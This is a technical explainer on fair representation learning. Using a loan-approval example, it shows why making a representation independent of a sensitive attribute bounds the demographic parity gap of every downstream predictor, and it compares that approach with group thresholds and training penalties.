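# Demographic parity as a constraint on learned representations rather than on model outputs

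## What it means to require demographic parity of a representation

Demographic parity is a standard fairness criterion for automated decisions. A model meets it when it gives all groups, such as men and women, the favourable outcome at the same rate. People usually apply the criterion to the decisions themselves, such as who gets a loan, an interview or a university place. It can also apply one step earlier, to the representation, which is the transformed data from which a model computes its decisions. If the representation has the same distribution for men and women, a model that uses no other input cannot accept one group at a higher rate than the other, even if its designer wants it to. Fair representation learning is the field that tries to build such representations.

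### From record to decision

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. Her record, X, holds her income, her debts, her postcode, how long she has had her job and how often she has paid a bill late. The sensitive attribute, A, is the group membership used to judge fairness, in this case her sex. An encoder turns X into a representation, Z, typically a list of numbers that need not match the entries in her record one by one. Some encoders also take A as an input, which can help them remove traces of A from Z. The bank sees only Z, which it feeds to a downstream predictor. The predictor returns a score, say a 0.81 chance that she will repay, and she gets the loan because the bank's threshold is 0.75.

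Parity can be imposed at three points along this chain. The producer of the data can choose an encoder that gives Z the same distribution among women as among men, which makes Z an independent representation. The bank can instead use the data unchanged and add a parity requirement when it trains its predictor, which is an output-level constraint. Or it can train without that requirement and adjust the model's scores or thresholds afterwards, which is post-processing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, observe that work on the representation generally does not depend on what happens downstream. The other two interventions each apply to one particular predictor.

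### The criterion and its neighbours

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the bank approves 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The parity gap is the absolute difference between the acceptance rates, 0.60 and 0.45, which is 0.15. A gap of 0 is exact parity, and a gap of 1 means the bank accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. For more than two groups, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest gap between any pair.

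Some authors prefer the ratio of the rates, which is 0.75 here. The choice matters when acceptance is rare. A lender that approves 6 per cent of men and 4.5 per cent of women has a parity gap of only 0.015, but its ratio is still 0.75.

Demographic parity depends only on the decision and the group. Other criteria also depend on the true label, which in this case is whether the applicant would repay.

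The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. If 70 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would repay, the base rates are 0.7 and 0.5.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. In lending, for example, men and women who would repay must have the same chance of approval as each other, and so must men and women who would default.

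Calibration by group requires a given score to correspond to the same frequency of positive labels in each group. If 80 per cent of the men with a score of 0.8 repay, 80 per cent of the women with that score must repay.

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, describes parity as too weak in one respect and too strong in another, because it ignores the true label. An employer can interview the best-qualified tenth of one group and the least-qualified tenth of the other and still satisfy parity. But in the example above, a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would violate parity, because it would approve 70 men and 50 women.

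### Why deleting the column is not enough

Leaving A out of the data does not keep a model from using it when other features carry the same information. Kilbertus points out that a first name is not normally a protected attribute, but it often reveals a person's gender. In lending, the notorious example is neighbourhood. Redlining means denying or limiting financial services in certain districts, generally because the people who live there are poor or are people of colour, and a lender can do it even if its data has no column for race.

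Features that are each weak proxies for group membership can together predict it well. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One such feature is nearly useless for guessing a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many of them. In a simple example, two groups are of equal size, and each feature is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean that differs between the groups by 0.2. The best guess of a person's group from one feature is right 54 per cent of the time. With 100 independent features it is right 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 about 98 per cent.

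A predictor can still use A after its column is deleted if the remaining features together reveal it. If using A improved accuracy before, training will tend to recover A from those features and arrive at essentially the same function, even if nobody intends or notices this. An encoder meant to hide A therefore has to change the other features too, and it has to account for their combinations, which no one can inspect by eye.

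### Producers and consumers

In the loan example, one party turned X into Z and another made the decision. The data producer builds and releases the representation, and the data consumer trains predictors on it. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, cast a credit bureau as the producer and a bank as the consumer, with a government authority overseeing them. For each new applicant, the bureau computes Z and sends it to the bank, which uses it to make the decision. The bureau does not need to know who repaid earlier loans, which is convenient because that information may belong to the bank. The bureau also leaves the repayment labels unchanged, so the bank still has an incentive to predict them accurately. McNamara and colleagues think separating the roles is worthwhile even within a single organisation, for the sake of transparency.

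The producer of a representation may have many consumers and know few of them. Luo and colleagues mention language models such as BERT and GPT-4, whose general representations of text are used to build many kinds of classifiers. Such a producer cannot check each classifier for parity, and some of the tasks the classifiers will perform do not exist yet when it releases the data.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes two kinds of consumer that the producer of a representation should guard against. An indifferent consumer wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial consumer actively tries to discriminate by A. The indifferent bank is surely more common, but the producer should design Z with the adversarial one in mind. A bank that uses Z to pursue profit cannot produce a larger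 parity gap than one that uses Z to make the gap as large as possible, so any limit on the adversarial bank's gap also applies to the indifferent bank's.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, distinguish the requirements on a representation Z by which predictors must be fair. If consumers care only about accuracy, only the most accurate predictors on Z must be fair. If consumers may be malicious, every predictor on Z must be fair. If they want to be fair, Z need only allow some predictor that is both fair and close to the most accurate. Most work on fair representations assumes that consumers may be malicious. *FARE* (2022), a paper on provable guarantees, describes the result as a division of responsibility in which the producer is responsible for fairness and consumers can ignore it.

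### Where the idea came from

The two-party setting goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which used an example from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* report. A tracking network named [x+1] collected website visitors' browsing history, location and shopping behaviour and sorted each visitor into one of 66 categories. One category, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just over $50,000. Capital One used the visitor's category to decide which credit card to show. The concern was that this could lead to steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. Dwork and colleagues treated the network as a trusted data owner and the card company as a vendor that did not have to be trusted, and they placed the fairness requirement on the owner's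 mapping from people to categories.

That requirement was that similar people receive similar treatment, rather than parity. It relies on a publicly agreed measure of how far apart two people are for the task at hand. The owner assigns each person a category at random, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. Any function the vendor then applies to the categories still treats similar people similarly. The later guarantee about downstream predictors has the same form.

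Dwork and colleagues made parity a second, optional condition on the mapping. They valued it because it neutralises proxies by ensuring that a person's category provides no evidence about membership in the protected group. But they thought it inadequate by itself. Suppose the most talented students go into engineering in one community and into finance in another. A firm that looks for talent among economics graduates can satisfy parity and still pick the wrong people from the first community, because it ignores which community each person belongs to. Parity for a group also does not imply parity for its subgroups, so a vendor can target some members of the group and avoid others. When two groups were far apart on the agreed measure, similar treatment did not produce parity. For that case, they offered a variant that enforces parity between the groups and keeps similar treatment within each.

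In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, saw two obstacles to its scheme. Someone had to supply the measure of similarity, and the scheme covered only a fixed set of people. They proposed to learn the mapping from data, so that it would apply to any future applicant, and made parity an explicit aim of the learning. The representation was to keep as much information about each person as possible while removing whatever identified the protected group. As before, an impartial party would build the mapping and a vendor would classify. They hoped that such a "sanitized" representation could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", with no change to the algorithm. That hope has largely guided the field, though Lechner and colleagues dispute it because the pool of applicants differs from one lender or branch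 to the next.

### The formal requirement

For two groups, the requirement is that

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) for every set S of possible representations.

Demographic parity of a representation means that, for any region of the representation space, the same share of each group falls into that region. Equivalently, the representation Z is statistically independent of group membership A. *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) defines demographic parity for representations this way, and states as a theorem that every algorithm applied to such a representation also satisfies demographic parity.

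Requiring Z to be independent of the protected attribute is stronger than requiring equal acceptance rates for one decision. Let Z be a coarse credit grade with three values, distributed as follows.

| Grade | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 10 |
| Low | 10 | 50 |

A bank that lends only to applicants with a high grade accepts 40 per cent of each group. Its parity gap is 0, so an auditor who looked only at this bank would find nothing wrong. A second bank lowers the threshold and also lends to applicants with a medium grade. It accepts 90 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women, a gap of 0.4. Independence would rule out this grading, because it requires every grade to be equally common among men and women, including the grades that the first bank rejects.

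The requirement also applies to Z as a whole, so checking its features one at a time is not enough. Suppose Z consists of two binary digits, and each digit is 1 for half the men and half the women. Neither digit alone gives any information about sex. But if the two digits always agree for men and always differ for women, the pair determines sex, and a consumer who accepts only applicants with matching digits accepts every man and no woman.

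Equal averages are not sufficient either. In the original formulation, by Zemel and colleagues, the encoder gives each person a set of probabilities over a fixed number of prototypes, which are representative points in the data. Their parity condition requires that a random member of either group has the same chance of being assigned to each prototype. If the vendor receives only the prototype drawn for each applicant, this makes the representation independent of group. If the vendor receives the probabilities themselves, the condition equalises only their group averages. With two prototypes, for example, every man could have 50–50 probabilities, while half the women are certain to be assigned to one prototype and half to the other. The averages match, yet a rule that accepts only the 50–50 cases accepts all the men and none of the women. Zemel and colleagues derived equal average decisions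 for the linear classifier in their own model, which cannot express such a rule.

Exact independence is rarely achievable with real data, so practitioners allow a tolerance. Luo and colleagues call a representation ε-fair if the parity gap is at most ε for every downstream model and every task. With ε = 0.05, a bank that decides from Z alone cannot have acceptance rates for men and women that differ by more than five percentage points.

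A representation Z can meet all of these conditions and still be useless. Random noise unrelated to the applicant is independent of her sex, and *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* lists it as a simple way to satisfy the definition. A bank that received only noise could do no better than treat all applicants alike or choose among them at random. Producers therefore also try to keep Z useful, which Kilbertus describes as the condition that a predictor trained on the new representation can still predict the true outcome with high accuracy. This aim conflicts with independence when the groups have different base rates.

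## Why independence carries over to every downstream predictor

A bank that sees only the representation Z approves applicants with certain values of Z and refuses the rest. If every value is equally common among men and women, then whichever values the bank approves, it approves the same proportion of each group. If Z depends slightly on the sensitive attribute A, approval rates can differ slightly. The largest parity gap any bank can produce is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z.

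### Exact independence

Write the bank's decision as Ŷ = h(Z), where h is any function that returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Let S be the set of values of Z that h approves. Then

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) = P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The first and last equalities follow from the definition of S. The middle one follows from independence, which holds for every set. The parity gap is therefore zero for any h, whether it is a simple cut-off or a large neural network, and even if the bank chose it to discriminate.

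A bank may also leave part of the decision to chance, for instance by holding a lottery among borderline applicants. Let r(z) be the probability that it approves an applicant whose representation is z. As long as r(z) is the same for men and women, the approval rate in group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ r(z) P(Z = z | A = a), summed over all z,

and independence makes this sum the same for both groups. The condition on r(z) means that the bank's source of chance must be independent of A given Z. A computer's random number generator meets that condition. Order of arrival does not, if men tend to apply earlier in the day. Nor is it enough for the source to be independent of A by itself. Recall the two binary digits that reveal sex only as a pair. A bank that received the first as Z and used the second as its coin toss could still approve exactly the men.

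*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* uses information theory to prove the same result for attributes with any number of values and for randomized encoders. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures how much Z reveals about A, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. By the data processing inequality, processing Z cannot increase this information, so I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(Z; A) = 0. If A combines several attributes, such as sex and race, the decision is also independent of each one separately. A producer who makes Z independent of the combination can therefore prevent the subgroup targeting that worried Dwork and colleagues.

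The form of the output does not matter either. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) observes that a regression model built on an independent representation satisfies parity just as a classifier does. If the bank computes a score from Z, the distribution of scores is the same for men and women, so approval rates match at every threshold.

Neither proof uses the true label, so the producer doesn't need labels or knowledge of the consumers' tasks. Equalized odds depends on the label, so a producer enforcing it must know the task. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that predictions from a perfectly independent representation can still violate equalized odds as badly as possible.

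*Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) answers the objection that an employer can satisfy parity while choosing well in one group and badly in the other. If a representation holds little information about A, nobody who works from it can tell which group a candidate belongs to. This prevents users of the representation from carrying out such a scheme, but whoever builds the encoder still can. An encoder that takes A as an input could assign codes to men according to their creditworthiness, and assign the same codes to women in the same proportions but at random. Z would be independent of A and every bank that used it would satisfy parity, but the women who got loans would be no more creditworthy on average than the women who did not.

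### The largest gap that any predictor can produce

Encoders trained on real data usually leave some dependence between Z and A. Suppose an encoder gives each loan applicant one of three codes, with these probabilities:

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Women | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to the same event:

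TV = max over all sets S of |P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1)|.

When Z takes finitely many values, this is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2.

A predictor that does not use chance approves some set of codes. Its parity gap is the difference between the probability that a man has a code in that set and the probability that a woman does. The largest gap over all such predictors is therefore the total variation distance, by definition. With three codes there are only eight predictors to check:

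| Codes approved | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A bank that approves only code 1 produces the largest possible gap, as do three other predictors. The gap is zero for a bank that approves only code 2, and also for one that approves codes 1 and 3, because the surplus of men with code 1 cancels the surplus of women with code 3. The distance of 0.2 is therefore an upper limit, and a particular bank's gap depends on which codes its task leads it to approve.

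Chance cannot push the gap above this ceiling. For a predictor with approval probabilities r(z), the gap is

|Σ r(z) [P(Z = z | A = 0) − P(Z = z | A = 1)]|.

The gap is largest when r(z) is 1 for codes more common among men and 0 for codes more common among women, or the reverse. If a bank approved a random half of the applicants with code 1 and rejected everyone else, it would accept 25 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, a gap of 0.1. The same sum limits the gap in numerical outputs. If a bank uses Z alone to set credit limits between $0 and $10,000, the average limits for men and women can differ by at most 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,000.

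Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, derive the ceiling from a more general form of the data processing inequality. Applying the same processing, random or not, to two distributions cannot move them further apart. The ceiling therefore holds after any number of intermediaries, as long as each works only from the codes it receives. If another firm merges codes 1 and 3 before passing the data on, 70 per cent of each group has the merged code and the distance falls to 0. If it merges codes 1 and 2, the distance stays at 0.2.

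With more than two groups, the largest possible gap is the largest total variation distance between any two of them. This ceiling limits the difference between acceptance rates but gives little control over their ratio. Suppose 1 per cent of men and no women receive a certain code, while all the other codes are almost equally common in both groups. A lender that approves only applicants with the rare code has a parity gap of 0.01, but the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.

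Luo and colleagues decided against using total variation in their method because they knew of no function relating it to the parity gap. But for yes-or-no decisions, the largest possible parity gap equals the total variation distance. In practice, this distance is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

### Turning a classifier into an adversary

We can also measure the dependence between Z and A by how well a model can predict A from Z. Such a model is called an adversary when the encoder is trained to make those predictions less accurate. Madras and colleagues showed that any downstream classifier can serve as an adversary with little change, so the success of the best adversary limits the parity gap of every classifier.

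Their argument scores the adversary by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of men it identifies correctly and the share of women it identifies correctly. A model that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Let A = 0 stand for men and A = 1 for women. The adversary h tries to maximise

L(h) = P(h = 0 | A = 0) + P(h = 1 | A = 1) − 1,

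which is 2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1.

Now take any classifier g that approves men more often than women. Let h guess "man" whenever g approves an applicant and "woman" whenever g refuses one. This adversary is right about the men whom g approves and the women whom g refuses, so

L(h) = P(g = 1 | A = 0) + P(g = 0 | A = 1) − 1 = P(g = 1 | A = 0) − P(g = 1 | A = 1).

The last expression is the parity gap of g. If g favours women, reversing the guesses gives the same result. The best possible adversary does at least as well as this one, so for any classifier g, its L is at least as large as the parity gap of g.

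Madras and colleagues needed only this inequality, but the construction also works in reverse. Any adversary that beats chance becomes a classifier with a parity gap of L(h) if the bank approves everyone the adversary takes for a man. It follows that

largest parity gap = total variation distance = 2 × (best balanced accuracy) − 1.

Shen and colleagues, who credit McNamara and colleagues with the bound on parity, use this quantity to define how fair a representation is.

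With the three codes, the bank that approves only code 1 becomes an adversary that guesses "man" for code 1 and "woman" for codes 2 and 3. It is correct for 50 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 0.6, and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The bank that approves codes 1 and 2 becomes an adversary that is correct for 80 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, so its balanced accuracy is also 0.6. No adversary can do better on these codes. A balanced accuracy of 0.6 is only 0.1 above that of a coin toss, but it allows a difference of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

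The adversary has to take Z itself as input. If it received only the decisions of the bank that approves code 2, it could do no better than 0.5, because those decisions are independent of sex. It would not detect the gap that another bank could produce from the same codes.

Ordinary accuracy cannot replace balanced accuracy when the groups differ in size. In the US census data used in Zhao and Gordon's experiments, 67.3 per cent of the people are men. With that mix of applicants, "man" would be the better guess for all three codes. Even code 3, which women receive twice as often as men, would go to slightly more men (0.673 × 0.2 = 0.135 of all applicants) than women (0.327 × 0.4 = 0.131). The most accurate adversary would therefore always predict "man" and be right 67.3 per cent of the time, the same accuracy it would have without Z. Yet a bank using Z could still produce a parity gap of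 0.2. Balanced accuracy detects this because it weights the two groups equally, as the parity gap does.

Luo and colleagues give another formula for the same gap. With both the decision and the group coded as 0 or 1,

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A).

If the groups are equal in size and a bank approves only applicants with code 1, the absolute covariance is 0.05 and the variance of A is 0.25, so the gap is again 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The variance does not depend on the predictor, so the predictor with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest gap. A developer can therefore train an adversary to maximise the absolute covariance. However, the limit on the gap comes from the best possible adversary, and a weaker one can understate it.

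### The mutual information bound

Many methods train encoders to reduce the mutual information between Z and A. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier work often justified this by the data processing inequality, and that this justification is incomplete. The inequality guarantees that the decision carries no more information about A than Z does, but it does not bound the parity gap that this amount of information allows. Their theorem bounds that gap, and its proof has three steps.

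Let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of Z in the two groups, π the share of the population with A = 1, and M the distribution of Z in the whole population. The mutual information is a weighted average of how far each group is from the whole:

I(Z; A) = (1 − π) KL(P₀ ‖ M) + π KL(P₁ ‖ M).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Pinsker's inequality then states that this divergence, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Gupta and colleagues use a slightly sharper version. Finally, since M is a mixture of the two groups, its distance from P₀ is π × TV and its distance from P₁ is (1 − π) × TV. Putting these together gives I ≥ 2π(1 − π) × TV², and therefore

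largest parity gap ≤ √( I / (2π(1 − π)) ).

For two groups of equal size this simplifies to √(2I).

Gupta and colleagues use the full sum of absolute differences as the limit on the gap. That sum is twice the total variation distance, so their bound is about twice as loose as one that uses the total variation distance itself.

In the three-code example with equal groups, M is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The divergence from M is 0.0305 nats for men and 0.0288 for women, so the mutual information is about 0.030 nats. The bound √(2I) is about 0.24, a little above the true maximum of 0.2. The published version of the bound gives about 0.49.

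The simpler formula, √(2I), is unsafe when the groups are unequal. If 90 per cent of applicants are men, the mutual information falls to about 0.011 nats, although the codes and the worst gap have not changed. The full formula gives 0.25, which is still a valid limit. The simpler one gives 0.15, so a producer who used it would promise a smaller gap than a bank could produce.

For equal groups, a producer can translate a tolerated gap into the other two measures as follows.

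| Tolerated gap | Highest allowed balanced accuracy of the best adversary | Mutual information that is low enough (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.00125 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

The limits on balanced accuracy are exact, but those on mutual information are sufficient, not necessary. For example, the three codes meet a tolerance of 0.2 even though their mutual information of 0.030 nats exceeds the limit of 0.02.

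Luo and colleagues consider the published bound too loose for practical use. They cite a result of Gupta and colleagues on census data in which a mutual information of about 0.035 nats corresponded to a parity gap of about 0.15. To guarantee that gap through the published bound, a producer would have to reduce the mutual information to 0.0025 nats, one-fourteenth of the reported value. The tighter formula would allow about 0.010 nats, which accounts for part of the difference. The bound may be less loose than the remaining difference suggests, because the gap of 0.15 appears to come from classifiers trained to predict income, and the worst predictor on the same representation could have a larger gap.

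The bound's looseness can hurt predictive performance. When Luo and colleagues trained encoders to satisfy the published bound with a tolerance of 0.2, the downstream gaps were near zero, but predictive performance was relatively poor. The encoders had removed more information than the tolerance required, partly because the method also had to overestimate the mutual information.

Small groups make the bound much weaker. For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues replace π with the share of the smallest group. One of Luo and colleagues' datasets records the marital status of people in California in five categories, the smallest of which contain about 2 per cent of the people. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 on this dataset, the published bound would require a mutual information below about 0.000002 nats. The total variation distance between two groups does not have this problem, because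 it does not depend on their size.

### What the guarantee assumes

The exact result and all the bounds rest on three premises.

1. The predictor sees only Z. It may add chance, but it may not use anything else that reveals A once Z is known. If the encoder is random, the predictor may see only one draw per person. Recall the encoder that assigns every man to one of two prototypes by a fair coin toss, while each woman always gets the same one. A single draw is independent of sex, but two draws for the same person always match for women and match only half the time for men.

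2. The predictor applies the same rule to everyone. In the sums above, r(z) does not depend on A. A bank that knows each applicant's sex could approve every man and refuse every woman, even if Z were exactly independent.

3. The people it judges come from the population for which independence holds. The proofs compare the distributions of Z among the men and women who actually face the decision, and these can differ from lender to lender.

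## Choosing between the representation, the training loss and the final decision

A bank that makes only one kind of decision can satisfy parity without an independent representation, either by setting separate thresholds for men and women or by training its model with a penalty on the difference between the two groups. For a single known task, no independent representation allows more accurate decisions than the best rule that satisfies parity directly. An independent representation becomes useful when its producer does not know what tasks others will use it for, or does not trust them to be fair.

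### Group thresholds

Post-processing starts from a finished model. Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score equal to the true chance of repayment, and 100 men and 100 women score as follows.

| Score | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 20 |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the bank approves 70 men and 50 women, a parity gap of 0.2. It can expect to judge 75 per cent of the applicants correctly.

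To remove the gap, the bank leaves the scores unchanged and sets a separate threshold for each sex. It could approve 50 men and 50 women by turning away 20 men who score 0.7, which would lower its accuracy to 71 per cent. Or it could approve 70 of each by accepting 20 of the 30 women who score 0.4, perhaps chosen by lottery, which would lower its accuracy only to 73 per cent.

No rule that satisfies parity does better on these scores. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, prove that the most accurate such rule always approves the same top fraction of each group. If a rule approves one woman and refuses another with a higher score, swapping them leaves the approval rate for women unchanged and lowers the expected number of errors. The bank then has only to choose the common approval rate. Raising it a little approves the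 next-best men and the next-best women. When the groups are equal in size, this lowers the expected number of errors as long as their two scores add up to more than 1. The scores are 0.7 and 0.4 between 50 and 70 per cent, and both are 0.4 just beyond 70 per cent, so the bank should raise the rate to 70 per cent and stop there.

The lottery matters when many people share a score. In one of Agarwal and Deshpande's examples, the only ways to satisfy parity without a lottery are to approve everyone or no one, and both are wrong half the time. A rule with a lottery is wrong three-eighths of the time. But someone who applies twice may get different answers.

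Group thresholds also treat people with the same score differently. In the example, the bank refuses every man who scores 0.4 but gives a woman with that score a two-in-three chance of approval. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that enforcing parity on groups that differ always produces such inconsistencies.

The bank needs to know A for each applicant when it decides, as well as for the people whose scores it uses to set the thresholds. OxonFair, a toolkit that *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes, partly avoids this requirement by using inferred group membership to adjust the thresholds when actual membership is unavailable.

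For a new task, the bank trains a new model in the ordinary way and then sets new thresholds, which takes little computing. But the thresholds affect only the decisions the bank uses them for. If the bank passes the raw scores to another lender, that lender can use a single threshold of 0.5 and restore the gap of 0.2.

### A parity penalty during training

A bank can also build the requirement into training. A common version, which Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, study in image classifiers, minimises

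prediction error + λ × (average score of men − average score of women)².

At each step of training, the bank computes both terms on its data and adjusts the model to reduce their sum. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the bank will give up for a smaller difference. The bank doesn't know beforehand what difference a given λ will produce, so it trains several models with different values of λ and keeps one whose difference it can accept.

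The penalty uses average scores because an acceptance rate changes only when someone's score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training. Equal averages do not guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose every man scores 0.6, half the women score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. Both averages are 0.6 and the penalty is zero, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts all the men and only half the women. The bank therefore has to check the acceptance rates after training.

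This approach requires A for the training data but not for later applicants. The bank may not even have to see A, since Kilbertus developed cryptographic protocols for training fair models on encrypted sensitive data. Each new task or value of λ requires another full round of training with the penalty. As with thresholds, the constraint applies to only one model, and anyone who has the original data can train another without it.

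A penalty on the output also does not hide A inside the model, and Lohaus and colleagues found that it tends to make A easier to recover. They used CelebA, a collection of face photographs with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "young". From nine of these labels they formed 72 pairs, each with one label to predict and one to treat as the sensitive attribute. For each pair they trained networks with twelve values of λ, froze them, and trained a linear classifier to recover the sensitive attribute from the last layer before the output.

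In 71 of the 72 pairs, recovery of the attribute became more accurate as the penalty increased, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the task was to predict the label "attractive" and the sensitive attribute was gender, the heaviest penalties raised recovery accuracy by more than 8 percentage points, to 98 per cent.

The theorem about group thresholds may explain why. The most accurate way to satisfy parity is to treat the groups differently, and a network that does not receive A can approximate this only by inferring A. To test whether the penalised networks worked this way, Lohaus and colleagues built an explicitly group-aware network with one output for the task and one for gender, and added a multiple of the gender output to the task output. Its decisions matched those of a penalised network about as closely as those of a retrained copy did.

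They then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30 per cent of the decisions, whereas retraining with a different random seed changed about 7 per cent. So on at least some tasks, an output penalty amounts to applying a different threshold to each group, using an inferred A. This may matter legally because US law forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

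Explicit thresholds were also easier to control. On eight CelebA tasks, Lohaus and colleagues looked for models with at least 80 per cent less disparity than an unconstrained one. The penalty produced such a model for one task, while their two-output network and ordinary group thresholds each did so for all eight.

Developers often reuse a network's last layer as a representation for other tasks, so the linear classifier's 98 per cent accuracy matters in practice. If that accuracy is the same for men and women, some predictor built on the layer has a parity gap of 2 × 0.98 − 1 = 0.96, even if the network's own decisions are close to parity.

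### An independent representation

When the constraint is applied to the representation, the producer trains the encoder, freezes it and releases Z, and consumers train ordinary predictors on Z. The producer needs A to train the encoder, and again for each new person if the encoder takes A as an input. Consumers never need A, and they can train a predictor for a new task without retraining the encoder. The constraint applies to every consumer who works from Z alone.

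Agarwal and Deshpande show by construction what such an encoder can achieve when it knows A. In the loan example, the encoder ranks men and women separately by score, then cuts both rankings wherever the score changes in either of them. The cuts fall at 20, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent. Everyone between two neighbouring cuts gets the same code, with a lottery to split people with equal scores.

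| Code | Share of each group | Men's score | Women's score | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Each code is equally common among men and women, so the representation is independent of sex. A bank that sees only the codes and wants to maximise accuracy approves codes 1 to 4, whose holders repay more than half the time. It accepts 70 per cent of each group and classifies 73 per cent of applicants correctly, the same results as the best group thresholds give. A more cautious lender, for whom a default costs more than a missed customer, can approve only codes 1 to 3, or only 1 and 2, and still have the best parity rule for its own costs.

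Men and women with equal scores still receive unequal treatment. Code 4 groups men who score 0.7 with women who score 0.4, and the bank must treat everyone with that code alike. But the encoder has already used sex to assign the codes, so a man who scores 0.4 gets code 5 or 6, and the bank refuses him.

The construction also depends on knowing the repayment scores. Its codes preserve only each person's rank in creditworthiness within their own group, so they would be of little use to a bank for detecting fraud. An encoder for unknown tasks has to preserve much more, without a score to guide it.

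### When there is one known task

The codes and the group thresholds reached the same accuracy because the same limit applies to both. An encoder and any predictor built on its independent Z together form a rule that maps a person's original data to a decision. That rule satisfies parity, so it cannot be more accurate than the best parity rule on the original data.

Conversely, the best parity rule on the original data produces a yes-or-no decision that can be released as the representation. Parity makes "yes" equally common in both groups, and "no" too, so the decision is independent of group membership. A consumer who receives it can approve everyone, approve no one, follow it or reverse it, and all four options have a parity gap of 0. The best accuracy is therefore the same whether parity is imposed on the representation or on the decision. The argument extends to approximate parity, because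 a decision with a gap of 0.05 is a representation on which no consumer can produce a gap above 0.05.

This comparison assumes that the encoder and the direct rule have the same inputs. An encoder that uses A can outperform a penalised model that does not use it, but so can a model with group-specific thresholds.

Independence of Z is therefore sufficient for parity in one decision, but not necessary. After adjusting its thresholds, the bank could safely release only its decisions, because the underlying scores are still distributed differently among men and women.

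Group thresholds do not combine well with an independent representation, because the guarantee for Z requires the same rule for everyone. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) also states this condition. For example, a consumer that approves codes 1 to 4 for men but 1 to 5 for women accepts 70 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women.

*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) uses the one-bit argument to criticise how the field tests its methods. Most papers train a representation with the labels of one task and judge it by accuracy and fairness on that same task. The producer of any such representation could replace it with their own yes-or-no prediction for the task and get the same result, so the test cannot distinguish a rich representation from a single bit.

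### How the methods compare in practice

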